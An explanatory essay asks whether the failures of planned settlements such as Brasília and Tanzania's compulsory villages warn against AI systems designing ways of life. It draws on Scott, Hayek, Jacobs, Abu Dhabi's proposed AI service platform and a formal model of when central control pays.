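# Whether the failures of planned settlements warn against AI systems designing ways of life

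## What planned settlements are and how AI systems could design ways of life

A planned settlement is a town, village or district where an authority decided the layout and intended daily life before residents arrived. States and firms built many of them in the twentieth century, usually hoping to improve residents' lives, and several of the best known went badly. Some writers take those failures as a warning that AI systems should not try to design a good life for strangers, since expert planners could not. Others reply that AI can learn what the planners never knew, correct its mistakes and fit its arrangements to each person.

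Planning a town and using an AI system to arrange its residents' days look quite different. A town plan sets where the houses, school and market will stand, and the layout is hard to change once it is built. A family who would rather live above their shop can't do so if all the shops are half a mile away. An AI system may leave the buildings alone. It sets the bus timetable around the commutes it has recorded, books clinic appointments and picks a child's next lesson, and it can change all of these the next day. The question is whether the history of planned settlements is any guide to such AI systems.

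A way of life is the settled pattern of a group's work, housing, family life, customs and shared decisions. Because these parts affect one another, a planner who only moves houses can change the rest. For example, grandparents who used to look after the children may now live too far away to do so. A blueprint is a detailed design, fixed in advance, for how people are to live. A plan that assigns every household a type of flat, a canteen and a workplace is a blueprint. Many street plans are not detailed enough to count. A grid of building plots, for instance, leaves open who will live there and what they will do.

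Three more terms come from the political scientist James C. Scott. Local knowledge, or *mētis*, is practical knowledge of a particular place and its people, such as which field floods in a wet spring or which two families will not share a well. Much of it is never written down. Legibility is how easily an outside authority can see, record and act on what people do. A village of numbered houses along a straight road is more legible to a tax collector than one where only the neighbours know who farms which strip, though it may be no better to live in. High modernism is strong confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. Scott argues that it shaped both Brasília, the capital that Brazil built inland, and Tanzania's resettlement of farmers into planned villages.

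Some scholars see the same confidence in present-day plans for cities that run on data. Paone's *The smart city project* treats the smart city as a contemporary urban utopia that has technocratic roots in cybernetics (the study of control through feedback) and that global technology corporations later promoted. This history is a reason to compare smart cities with older planned settlements, but it does not show whether the old failures would recur, since an idea that developed from a failed one may still work.

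### Four ways AI could design how people live

"AI designing ways of life" can mean several arrangements that share little besides the technology, so an argument against one may not apply to another.

Using AI as a tool in a planner's office is closest to the old practice. The software drafts layouts, forecasts traffic or compares a hundred sites for a school, and officials choose among the results and answer for the choice. Such tools exist, and Abu Dhabi's Department of Municipalities and Transport is developing an AI and digital twin platform that TradeArabia's *Abu Dhabi advances smart city plans with AI and digital twin platform* (2026) describes as a shared foundation for city management. A digital twin is a computer model of a real place, kept current with data, on which a planner can test a road closure before ordering it. AI is also entering routine government administration. The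 Department of Government Enablement (2026), an Abu Dhabi agency, announced a partnership with the AI company Inception that starts with procurement and staff management. These tools let planners work faster and see more options, but the planner's role has hardly changed.

AI could also operate a town's services, deciding within limits set by people when buses run, how much power a district draws or which patient a clinic sees next. Residents would adjust their routines to the services, so over some years these small decisions could shape a way of life as firmly as a street plan does, without anyone designing a daily routine. Parts of this exist, such as apps that combine many government services, but a whole town run by one such system is still only planned. Developers call it a "cognitive city", one whose systems learn from residents and anticipate what they need. Saudi Arabia's NEOM project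 has promoted the idea for years but has not yet put it into practice, according to Middle East AI News' *Bold Technologies to develop AI cognitive city platform*.

A personal assistant instead works with one household at a time. People already use such assistants. In June 2026 the company Domus Next (2026) launched SuperNori, an AI agent for families that it presents as proactive and as a way to lighten the unseen work of running a home. An assistant advising one household designs nothing for anyone else, but if millions of people take advice from the same few assistants about where to live, which school to pick and how to spend a Sunday, their choices may begin to shift together. Whether that counts as design is open to question, since no one has drawn a plan. However, the companies behind the assistants decide the assistants' goals and which options they present, which is at least part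 of what a planner does.

The remaining possibility is a system far more capable than today's that sets the institutions of a whole society: its rules on property, schooling and family life, and its procedures for making shared decisions. No such system exists, and no society has given an AI system that authority. Much of the disagreement is about what people should allow such a system to do if someone builds it. It would also have the widest reach, so its mistakes could harm a whole society rather than one town.

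### Aion Sentia in Abu Dhabi

The best-publicised plan for AI to run a town's services is Aion Sentia, which began as a deal between two companies. Armellini (2025), in *Italy's Synapsia signs $2.5 billion deal with UAE's Bold Technologies*, reported the terms for Reuters, citing Daniele Marinelli, chief executive of the Italian AI company Synapsia. Synapsia would supply AI to handle transport, parking and disaster response in Abu Dhabi. Bold Technologies, a security firm according to EnterpriseAM's *Italian firm clinches USD 2.5 bn urban management contract for Abu Dhabi*, would pay $2.5 billion in five instalments over 18 months, subject to milestones. The two would form a new company, My Aion Inc., and list it on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange between 2027 and 2029.

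By May 2025 the project had its name and a wider scope. The developers' announcement, published in Aletihad's *BOLD Technologies, My Aion Inc. partner to launch AI-powered urban infrastructure initiative* (2025), added energy, education, healthcare and digital services to transport. It also put the $2.5 billion under a build-operate-transfer model, in which a contractor builds a system, runs it for a period and then hands it over. Contractors in such schemes normally recover their costs while they run the system, which is hard to reconcile with a customer paying the whole sum within 18 months. My Aion had 63 employees at the time, or about $40 million of contract per employee.

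The Tribune's *Abu Dhabi to launch world's first AI cognitive city by 2027* reports that the developers set 2027 as the completion date and promised a first launch in Abu Dhabi within 18 months. Residents would use the system through MAIA, a mobile app that connects them to transport, smart-home controls and health services. MAIA would keep what the company calls a Personal Profile Graph, a linked record of each user's preferences, routines and personal relationships that grows with use. It would use this record to make decisions in real time.

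Arab Digital Economy's *AeonCynthia in Abu Dhabi* describes some of the uses promised for MAIA. It would review a household's monthly energy consumption and recommend savings. It would plan commutes on driverless public transport based on a person's habits, give preliminary medical consultations, and send health reminders based on medical history and daily behaviour. It would also choose a restaurant for a user's birthday dinner and book the table. In an emergency, it would use sensor data to alert the authorities. A planner in the 1950s had a census and perhaps a survey of the site. If MAIA worked as promised, it would make individual residents legible in far more detail than any census did.

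Residents might have little idea how much such a system records. Ramokapane (2026) interviewed 19 people in two countries about smart cities and the data they collect, and found their understanding fragmented and often inaccurate. The sample is small and the study is not about Aion Sentia specifically, but it gives some reason to doubt that people learn how such a place works by living in it.

What's On's *Abu Dhabi to become massive AI hub* states that residents "will be required to use" the MAIA application, but gives no source. The developers' announcement in Aletihad contains no such rule, and neither do the accounts in The Tribune and Middle East AI News, so the claim is best left aside until the terms of use are available. A formal rule may not be what matters most, because residents would have to use MAIA whatever the terms said if it became the only practical way to catch a bus or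 see a doctor. How easily they could refuse or leave would then matter a good deal.

It is similarly unclear whether Aion Sentia is a place. Headlines called it the world's first AI city, and Arab Digital Economy wrote that My Aion would build and operate "the city" before transferring it to the Abu Dhabi authorities. But the announcement describes an AI platform for managing urban systems, and Marinelli told Reuters about management services for Abu Dhabi. Neither text gives a site, a street plan or a number of homes. On this evidence, Aion Sentia is a service platform for an existing city, with hopes of exporting it to others. It therefore falls outside the definition of a planned settlement, because people lived in the city before the platform was designed. They already have habits, neighbours and other ways of getting things done, which newcomers to a newly built town lack.

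As of December 2026, Aion Sentia remains a proposal. By the developers' timetable, the last instalment was due around September 2026 and the first launch around November. Arab Digital Economy asserted that progress was accelerating in 2026, but named no district, user or finished component. The same article gives estimates of $6.5 billion added to Abu Dhabi's economy and more than 5,000 jobs, without saying who made the estimates. Most of the coverage traces back to the promoters. The Tribune, for example, carried a news agency's summary of a *Khaleej Times* article that rests largely on Marinelli's statements. Aion Sentia therefore shows clearly what some developers would like to build, but provides no evidence about how residents fare under such a system.

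Abu Dhabi may end up with AI systems running a large part of its public services even if Aion Sentia never opens. The Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government* sets out a strategy that commits 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) over 2025 to 2027, with the goal of using AI across all of the emirate's digital services. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports further agreements, which followed a November meeting between the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

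### How the argument from analogy works

The warning from planned settlements is an argument from analogy. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some planned settlements failed because of a certain cause.
2. AI systems that design ways of life would have the same cause at work in them.
3. So those systems are likely to fail in a similar way.

Whether the failures of planned settlements warn against AI systems designing ways of life depends on what caused those failures. Suppose a company town with straight streets and identical houses emptied out because its mine closed. That is a warning for a similar-looking town only if it also depends on a single mine. Likewise, it proves little that an AI developer and a 1950s planning ministry both talk about science, efficiency and a better life, since they may differ in whatever did the damage. A phone application and a concrete housing block, on the other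 hand, look nothing alike but might still fail for the same reason.

Writers on the subject offer three candidates for the cause. One is ignorance: the planners did not know enough about the place or about the people who would live there. Another is unaccountable power, which let planners impose a design on residents who had no means of stopping or changing it. The last is the practice of designing ways of life in detail at all, which on this view goes wrong even when the designer is well informed and answers to the residents. Combined with different beliefs about AI, these lead to four positions:

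- Planners failed for lack of local knowledge, and AI systems would fail too, because much of that knowledge never reaches any record from which they could learn.
- Planners failed for lack of local knowledge, but AI systems can gather it and correct their errors as they go, so the old failures are a poor guide.
- The main danger was the planners' power over residents, and AI increases that power however much it knows.
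- The mistake was to design in detail, so AI should at most help set general rules under which groups choose and change their own ways of life.

The two positions that attribute the failures to planners' ignorance share an account of the history but differ on what AI systems can learn, so evidence on that question could in principle decide between them. It would not persuade someone who blames planners' power. That person would be alarmed by the same detailed knowledge of residents that reassures others, because it makes the system a more effective tool for whoever controls it.

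The right remedy also depends on whether the causes worked together. Settlements may have failed only where planners were ignorant and residents could not overrule them. Fixing either fault would then have been enough, and a well-informed AI system might be safe even under an unaccountable owner. But if each fault could ruin a settlement by itself, better knowledge removes only one of the two dangers. The second position therefore holds only if something like the first account is true, or if ignorance caused nearly all the harm.

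Even if the analogy fails, AI design could still be unsafe, because AI systems could have faults that no planning ministry had. For example, the same error could reach every town on a shared platform overnight. The analogy is also stronger for some uses of AI than for others. A planner with better software works in the same sort of office, under the same sort of government, so any of the three causes could carry over almost unchanged. Personal assistants are less like the old cases because they involve no common plan for a town, and the power belongs to companies whose customers can, for now, mostly switch the assistants off.

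## The view that planners failed for lack of local knowledge and AI would too

People who hold this view think that cleverer planners would have failed too, because so little of what residents know is recorded, and that AI systems would miss it for the same reason. The history behind the view comes mostly from Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which he set out to explain why so many well-meant schemes to improve people's lives ended badly. He argues that an authority simplifies what it sees, acts on the simplification, and so destroys practices that its own plan relied on without acknowledging them.

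### How a plan can destroy what it relies on

Scott's model case is forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where foresters wanted to know how much timber, and therefore revenue, a forest would yield each year. They sorted the trees by size, calculated the volume of wood in a standard tree of each class and drew up tables. The tables left out whatever earned the treasury nothing, such as the leaves that villagers fed to cattle and the bark they used for medicine. This was only a narrow view of the forest until the foresters began planting new forests to match the tables, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. These were easy to count and fell, but the loss of everything else did severe ecological damage, and foresters eventually had to try to restore some of the old diversity.

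Governments have done similar things to people. A land register may list one owner for each field, although the whole village grazes its animals there after the harvest. Once the courts recognise only the register, the other villagers have no legal right to graze there. Scott compares such records to abridged maps that can remake the place they depict when backed by the power of a state.

The damage comes back to the planner because nothing complicated can be run by official rules alone. Scott's evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees protest by doing exactly what the rules say. Workers at Caterpillar went back to the engineers' official procedures, knowing this would slow production and lower quality, because they had long ago worked out faster methods. Scott concludes that formal order is always to some degree "parasitic on informal processes" that it can neither create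 nor maintain. A plan that leaves out those processes may still work if people can continue them unofficially, but it fails if it prevents them from doing so.

### Four conditions for disaster

An ignorant plan need not do much harm, then, and most do not end in famine or mass displacement. Scott argues that the worst disasters required four things together:

- Administrative ordering of nature and society, through censuses, land registers, standard measures and the like. These are ordinary tools of government, and welfare states need them as much as dictatorships do.
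- High-modernist belief, which gives officials the desire to remake a whole society.
- An authoritarian state that is willing and able to use force to carry out the design.
- A civil society too weak to resist, often because of war, revolution, economic collapse or colonial rule.

Where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens, Scott thinks that high modernism could even lead to useful reforms.

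Two of these conditions concern power and not knowledge, so people who blame the planners' power can cite the same book. A defender of the knowledge view can reply that the conditions explain how a government could push a bad plan through, while the lack of local knowledge explains why the plan was bad. Scott draws this distinction himself when he writes, after listing the conditions, that he has not yet explained why the plans failed. On this reading, a democratic government that knew nothing of local life would still draw up bad plans, though its citizens could stop those plans sooner.

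### Brasília

Juscelino Kubitschek, president of Brazil from 1956 to 1961, made building a new capital, Brasília, his top priority. The site was empty, state-owned land nearly 1,000 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. Lúcio Costa won the design competition in 1957 with very rough sketches, and Oscar Niemeyer was chief architect for the public buildings and model housing. Both followed the doctrines of the architect Le Corbusier, who wanted separate districts for housing, work, leisure and traffic. Le Corbusier saw ignoring local circumstances as a virtue. In a passage that the blog Slate Star Codex quotes in its *Book Review* of Scott, he praises the correct plan for taking no notice of existing customs or voters' complaints.

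The planners of Brasília grouped its apartment blocks into units called *superquadra*, each with about 360 flats and 1,500 to 2,500 residents. Each unit had its own nursery and primary school, and every four units shared a secondary school, a cinema, a social club, sports facilities and shops. Scott calls the result rational, healthy and rather egalitarian. His account of life there relies on *The Modernist City* (1989), an ethnography by the anthropologist James Holston.

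In older Brazilian cities, the street and the square were what Holston calls a "public visiting room". Children played there, adults shopped, strolled and played cards, religious processions passed through, and crowds sometimes gathered to protest. Costa and Niemeyer deliberately left this out of Brasília. The city had roads for cars, one enormous ceremonial plaza, and separate sectors for shops and entertainment. To see someone, residents usually had to go to that person's home or workplace. They complained that the city had no street corners. The first generation coined the word *brasilite*, roughly "Brasília-itis", for how it felt to live without the conversations and flirtations of the street.

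Holston asked a class of nine-year-olds, most of whom lived in *superquadra* flats, to draw a picture of home. Every child drew a free-standing house with a pitched roof. Scott admits that drawing such a house may only be a convention that children learn early. He also reports that residents liked the city's government facilities, high standard of living and safety for children.

The planners made no lasting provision for the more than 60,000 labourers who came to build the city, assuming they would leave when the work was done. Many stayed on land they had occupied, built houses, and organised to demand services and legal title. Politicians who wanted their votes conceded. Many richer residents also left the planned blocks for private houses and clubs of their own. By 1980, Scott reports, 75 percent of the population lived in settlements the planners had never anticipated, and the planned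 city held less than half of the 557,000 people projected for it.

Ignorance may not explain all of this. Anyone who asked the builders would have learned that they wanted to stay. The architects also knew that Brazilians used their streets, since abolishing the street was one of the design's aims. They seem to have missed how many purposes a street serves at once. A planner can reserve one sector for shopping and another for recreation, but can't assign a sector to chance meetings, such as running into a friend on the way to buy bread. A critic could still say that the architects understood this and wanted a different kind of Brazilian, in which case better information would not have changed the design. Scott himself suggests that the shock of living in Brasília may have been part of the city's purpose.

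### Tanzania's villages

Tanzania is a better case for the knowledge view, because the government wanted the new villages to grow more food and many were badly placed to do so. At independence, about 11 million of the country's 12 million rural people lived scattered across the land. Julius Nyerere, the president, wanted them to live in villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water and they could farm together with tractors. At first he insisted that every move be voluntary, but most people did not want to move on the government's terms, and in December 1973 he made village life compulsory.

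Scott estimates that the campaign, which ran until 1976, relocated at least 5 million people. Nyerere claimed more than 9 million, but some of the villages he counted existed only on paper and others were there already. Police and soldiers enforced the moves, and officials burned many homes so their owners could not return.

The planners knew little about the sites they chose and took little time to find out more. In the 1960s, officials often picked sites by looking for blank spots on the map, preferably near a road. The later campaign also favoured main roads, where officials could easily reach and supervise the villages, although many sites were far from water and firewood. During a trial run in the Dodoma region in 1970, planning teams had one day to plan each village, and the national campaign stretched them further. Roughly 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land that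 could not support permanent cultivation, so farmers had to walk a long way to usable plots.

Farming suffered in ways the farmers could have predicted. Officials moved some of them from land whose yearly floods their crops depended on to poor soil on higher ground. People who had lived beside their fields now lived too far away to guard the crops against pests. Crowding animals and people together encouraged epidemics, including cholera. Agricultural officers also pressed farmers to plant a single crop in straight rows. Many had been growing several crops together, such as coffee with bananas and beans, and there was already growing evidence that some of these mixtures were productive and good for the soil.

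Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975, but this is weaker evidence that planners lacked local knowledge than it seems. After two poor years, a drought in late 1974 halved the harvest, and Scott concedes that it is hard to say how much the resettlement added to the shortage. State marketing boards also paid so little for crops that farmers had almost no reason to grow a surplus. Particular mistakes, such as taking farmers off their flood plains, are better evidence of missing local knowledge than the national totals.

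Scott's boldest claim about Tanzania is that more time, more skill and gentler officials would not have saved the plan. He argues that farmers had adapted to their surroundings in too many ways, varying by place and season, for any state to gather and digest the information. We cannot confirm this from the history, because the government never tried a slow and consultative version on the same scale. If anything, the government's treatment of the Ruvuma Development Association counts against his claim, because officials there were told what local people knew and overruled them. The association was a group of fifteen communal villages that local activists had begun founding in 1960, and Nyerere at first held one of them up as a model. When the government ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested that the crop took too much labour and made no profit. The government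 banned the association in 1968.

An earlier failure in the same country had a simpler cause. After the Second World War, the British colonial government and a subsidiary of Unilever planned to clear 3 million acres of bush to grow peanuts. According to Scott, they allowed nine weeks for surveying, did much of it from the air, and ran no trials. The clay soil set hard in the dry season and the rain was irregular. By 1950 the scheme had cleared less than a tenth of the land and had harvested fewer nuts than it had sown. A soil map and a few test plots would have exposed these problems, and satellite images and sensors would make such a survey much easier today. If planners had only ever lacked this kind of knowledge, their failures would be a poor warning against AI.

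### Hayek and Jacobs on scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to think that much of it was not. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argues that no one mind ever has all the relevant facts, which exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by different people. He concedes that if one mind did have them all, including what everyone wanted and what resources were available, finding the best plan would be purely a matter of logic.

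Hayek accepts that a group of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but he is concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows which house has just come free, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Such knowledge cannot reach a central office as statistics, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek therefore wants to leave the decision to the person on the spot.

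That person still needs to know something about the wider world, and Hayek argues that prices supply this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and everyone who uses tin begins to economise. Hardly any of them know about the mine, but the price is all they need to know.

The economist Brad DeLong thinks that Scott was repeating Hayek's argument. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), he writes that any economist will read Scott's book as the final stage of the struggle against central planning by Hayek and the rest of the Austrian school. But Scott insists that his argument is not a case for unregulated markets, because large companies impose uniformity as readily as states do when it is profitable. If he is right, his warning applies to a company that runs a town's services as well as to a ministry.

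Levy (2010) points out that Scott's planners change society until they can know enough about it for their purposes, and that they often succeed. Surnames are one example. Scott's Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) explains that local names for people and places work well for those who already know them, whereas official names help a stranger who must identify people in many different places. A state that gives everyone a fixed surname learns who its subjects are, but it does so by changing how people live, without learning what the neighbours know.

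Jane Jacobs, a writer and campaigner against urban clearance in New York, found a similar kind of knowledge in city streets. Scott relies mainly on her book *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961) in his case against planners of Le Corbusier's school. Jacobs argued that these planners mistook visual tidiness for order. She thought a street of flats, bars, workshops and groceries, like the inside of an aircraft engine, looks chaotic to someone who does not understand it.

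Jacobs once saw from her window a man who seemed to be coaxing a little girl to go with him. Before she could decide what to do, the butcher's wife, the owner of the delicatessen, a fruit seller, a laundryman and two customers from a bar had come out to watch. They were there because the street had shops, and people on it at all hours, not because anyone had organised them. The delicatessen owner also kept a drawer of keys for neighbours who were expecting guests, a service that no public office could plausibly offer.

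On such a street each activity helps the others. A restaurant in a district of offices must earn nearly all its money between mid-morning and mid-afternoon. On a mixed street it can stay open into the evening, which brings customers to nearby shops and keeps more people around to notice trouble. A planner who moves the shops to a shopping centre may provide the right amount of floor space and still make the street less safe. Hayek's shipper knows about the half-empty steamer and could in principle report it. Jacobs's delicatessen owner knows about the keys but may have no idea that he is helping to keep the street safe, so a planner could interview every shopkeeper and still not learn of his role.

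### Three claims about what planners cannot know

The case for local knowledge combines three claims: there is too much information for a planner to process, people cannot put much of what they know into words, and some of the knowledge does not exist until people act and choose. A large gain in computing power would weaken some of these claims much more than others.

The claim about quantity is the easiest to answer. The amount of local knowledge was a serious obstacle for a Tanzanian official with one day to plan a village, but faster computers reduce that obstacle directly. Kiesling recounts in *AI and Economic Calculation* that economists who favoured planning, such as Oskar Lange, saw computation as the main constraint, and advances in computing have since strengthened their case on that point. Hayek's argument never depended on limits to computation, since he granted that the problem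 would be one of logic if somebody had all the facts.

The claim about words is harder to assess. Scott gives many examples of *mētis* that people can learn only by practice. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from written instructions. The captain of a large ship hands over to a local pilot near a port, because the pilot knows its currents, sandbars and winds from long experience. The philosopher Charles Peirce had people lift pairs of weights and judge which was heavier. After long practice they could detect very small differences, but they could not say what they felt. A questionnaire would not collect knowledge like this, and a faster computer would not help if the knowledge was never in its data.

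However, a machine can sometimes acquire knowledge that people cannot state. A system might learn to steer ships into a harbour from recordings of thousands of arrivals, without a pilot explaining how. Scott himself allows that measuring soil temperature might work as well as a folk rule for planting maize. According to legend, Native Americans told European settlers to plant it when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear.

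Scott contrasted *mētis* with *techne*, knowledge that experts can set out as explicit rules. In *High Modernism made our world* (2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell says that large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, are not *techne*, even if they are not *mētis* either. He leaves open whether machine learning can capture tacit knowledge better than the old planners' rules did.

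The claim about words therefore also has to assume that what residents know leaves too few traces for a system to learn from. This is sometimes plausible. Suppose a woman takes a longer route to her bus stop every morning to see whether an elderly neighbour has opened his curtains. Her phone records the route but not her reason, which she may never have mentioned to anyone, so a transport system might suggest a shorter route. A system with more data might work out the reason, for instance from a call she once made to a doctor. We would have to test AI systems to learn how often they can make such inferences, since Scott's history can't settle the question.

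If some knowledge does not yet exist, more computing power cannot supply it. A family may not know whether it would accept a smaller flat for a shorter commute until it has to choose between two real flats at real rents. The economist Lynne Kiesling makes a version of this argument about markets, holding that data are an incomplete substitute for knowledge. People judge what they would give up for what, and they buy and sell accordingly. This trading produces the prices that a computer can analyse, so a planner who abolishes it also loses the data.

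This is the strongest of the three claims, but it too has limits. An AI system could predict what the family would choose, and if its predictions were good enough, it would matter less that the family had not made the choice. The claim is also a stronger objection to a fixed plan than to a system that keeps adjusting. Costa had to settle the layout of Brasília before anyone lived there, whereas bus routes can be changed once it is clear where people work. To object to a system that adjusts, supporters of the claim have to argue that the system's arrangements would replace the choices it needs to learn from. For example, an app that always books the kind of restaurant a person liked last year may never collect evidence of what else that person would have enjoyed.

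### How the argument carries over to AI

The main recent attempt to apply this reasoning to AI is *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published in July 2026 by the AI company Thinking Machines. It cites both Hayek and Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who wrote *The Tacit Dimension*. Its examples are a chef working on a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging a display. Both pursue several goals at once and keep revising what they know as they see the results, so nobody could write all their knowledge into a database. The essay argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and private, and that more intelligence would not have helped. It concludes that anyone who tries to gather such knowledge for one central AI will meet the same difficulty.

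One objection is that AI has already overtaken people at some very hard tasks. The essay replies that chess and mathematics, where AI systems do well on their own, have two features that most work lacks. The goal is fixed and easy to state, such as winning the game or proving the theorem. No relevant knowledge is hidden either, since both players see the whole board and the rules of mathematics are the same everywhere. If this is right, a system could solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century and still lack the local knowledge needed to lay out a market square.

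The contrast explains why success in mathematics is poor evidence about town planning, but it does not show that AI systems must do badly wherever knowledge is hidden. Thinking Machines reports no test of that claim. Its one industrial example is Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back to its automated production lines to build up skill and knowledge. A task can also have one of the two features without the other. The goal of keeping a town's lights on is easy to state, and meters can supply most of the relevant facts. When a family is deciding who will look after a grandmother, the goal itself is in dispute and much of what matters has never been said aloud. Most of what a town does falls somewhere between these two cases.

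The essay also reaches a milder conclusion than the view it supports. It objects to AI that a few companies train centrally and then freeze, and it recommends models that each organisation can train on its own knowledge and keep updating. Thinking Machines builds tools for customising models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The essay is also mainly about organisations, whose members have at least some purposes in common, while the residents of a town may have little in common beyond living there. If a housing ministry trained a model on its own expertise, the ministry would be better informed, but the model would still lack the delicatessen owner's knowledge.

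Better computing could also make an ignorant planner more dangerous. Scott reports that Jacobs saw this happen with the statistical methods of the 1950s. Once planners could closely calculate the money, materials, energy and transport that rebuilding would take, they became bolder about clearing whole slums, but they still ignored the harm to the families they uprooted. Because they knew no more about the residents than before, they made the same mistake on a larger scale. An AI system that forecasts traffic, energy use and building costs very accurately could give officials similar confidence.

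Scott lists tasks for which central direction may be the best method, including flood control, transport networks and the control of epidemics. Soviet farming shows which tasks he would exclude. Collective farms did reasonably well with wheat, a hardy crop that needs little attention between sowing and harvest. They did badly with fruit and vegetables, which households grew on tiny private plots. Raspberries, for example, need the right soil, yearly pruning, several pickings and very careful handling.

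The tasks of running a town, like growing wheat and growing raspberries, differ in how much local knowledge they need. Water pressure, power supply and traffic lights can be managed by measurement and fairly uniform rules, and someone who accepts Scott's whole argument could let an AI system run them. Bringing up children, settling quarrels between neighbours and deciding how to spend a feast day depend far more on knowing the particular people. These activities make up much of a way of life, and the argument from local knowledge gives most reason to doubt an AI designer's ability to plan them.

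## The view that AI can supply the knowledge planners lacked

People who hold this view accept most of Scott's history but draw a different lesson from it. They agree that the planners knew too little. An official with one line on a form for each household has to leave out nearly everything about it, however good his intentions. They think a machine that can process, store and compare far more information than any office might not have to simplify so much.

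### Gathering, revising and fitting

Optimists say AI can gather local knowledge, revise a design continually and fit it to each person, which a bureaucracy working on paper could not do.

The land register left out the village's shared grazing. Clerks would have needed years to write down every such custom, and no court could have searched the result. A language model could record each villager's own account and search thousands of accounts in seconds. If registers were crude mainly because paper records were slow to write and search, that reason no longer applies. The argument still depends on villagers being able and willing to explain the custom.

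A planner who can keep revising needs to know less at the start. An AI system can run a bus timetable for a week, find out which buses were empty and try another, without first predicting where the residents of a new district will travel. Tanzania's government could learn that a village site was too dry only after moving people there, and by then officials had burned many of the old houses. Revision helps most when a mistake shows up soon and is easy to undo, as with a bad timetable. The effects of a bad school curriculum may take twenty years to appear, when it is too late to redo the children's schooling.

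Personalization, which uses data about each person to tailor arrangements to them, would remove the need to plan for a standard family. Brasília's planners gave every *superquadra* much the same schools, clubs and shops, so a household with unusual habits had to adapt or move. An AI system could offer one family an evening clinic and the next a morning one without deciding which lives better. This works for things that people use separately. But if one neighbour wants a shared square to be a quiet garden and another wants it to be a market, more data about each of them will not remove the conflict.

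Krier makes all three replies in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In the essay, each person has an AI agent that gradually learns their preferences, such as that they will tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. The agents bargain with one another. If a delivery firm plans a route past the home of a child with asthma, the family's agent asks for payment for the diesel fumes, and the firm either pays or reroutes the lorry. Noise limits and parking rules change as the bids change, which Krier calls a shift "from statute to thermostat". Krier concludes that AI can resolve the problem Scott described.

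Krier does not want a central planner, however, and thinks that picturing AI as one all-knowing machine repeats the planner's mistake. Someone can therefore believe that AI will capture local knowledge and still want households to make their own arrangements. Krier also concedes that before people can bargain, they must settle who has which rights, such as whether one neighbour may make noise or the other may have quiet. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute only because he needs the cash, and an AI agent that knew exactly what he would accept would not make the bargain fair.

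### A model of when central control pays

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) put part of this argument into mathematics in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek had argued that decisions belong with the person on the spot because that person's knowledge cannot be passed on to others. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what follows if AI makes it possible to pass that knowledge on.

Their model has two local managers and a headquarters, such as the managers of two cafés and their chain's head office. Each café has premises and ovens, and each manager has local knowledge, such as what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The managers and head office each decide how much effort to put into work that no contract can specify, such as mastering a local cuisine. Afterwards they bargain over the proceeds.

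Ownership matters because it affects how hard people try. A manager who owns her café can go on trading if talks with head office fail, so whatever she learns about the neighbourhood will pay off either way. If head office owns the café, she would be left with nothing, and she has less reason to learn. Against this, head office can make the cafés work better together. Two numbers measure these effects:

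- The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a little extra effort by a manager yields when headquarters directs the cafés jointly. If λ is 1 there is no gain, and if it is 1.5 the effort yields half as much again.
- Local autonomy, α, runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the value of that effort that a manager with her own café could obtain without headquarters.

Suppose first that the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred. Local ownership then always yields more in total, however large λ is, which is Hayek's conclusion in formal terms. Head office could do nothing with a café's ovens without knowing what that café's manager knows, so owning both sets of ovens would bring no coordination gain.

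If the knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own it together with the ovens, and central ownership yields more whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

The 3 comes from how the model divides the proceeds. It uses the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of them, a given manager joins before headquarters, so her effort counts only for what it would earn alone, which is α if she owns her café and nothing if she does not. In one order, only headquarters has joined before her, and her effort counts for λ under central ownership and 1 under local ownership. In the other two, everyone else has already joined, so ownership makes no difference. The four orders in which ownership matters add up to λ under central ownership and 1 + 3α under local ownership. If α is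 0.2, for example, the threshold is 1.6.

Head office may also have more cafés than it can keep track of. If there are N local units and headquarters can process only K of them, central ownership yields more whenever

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

This version assumes that the managers are alike. In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, the threshold is about 12.0 if headquarters can process 10 of them. Coordination would then have to make a manager's extra effort about twelve times as productive, because the other 90 managers have lost control of their cafés without gaining any coordination. The threshold falls to about 2.4 if headquarters can process 50 cafés, and to about 1.2 if it can process all 100. Autonomy has much less effect. Raising α to its maximum of 1 would increase the threshold for a headquarters that can process all 100 cafés from about 1.2 to about 2.0.

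Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make more knowledge transferable and to raise K. AI digitises old records, learns skills from recordings of experts at work, and finds patterns that no person could have listed. It can also take in hundreds of pages at once and search far larger stores of data. Their retail example is close to Hayek's own. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which lorry would travel half empty or which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but detailed sales data can now give Walmart's analysts the advantage.

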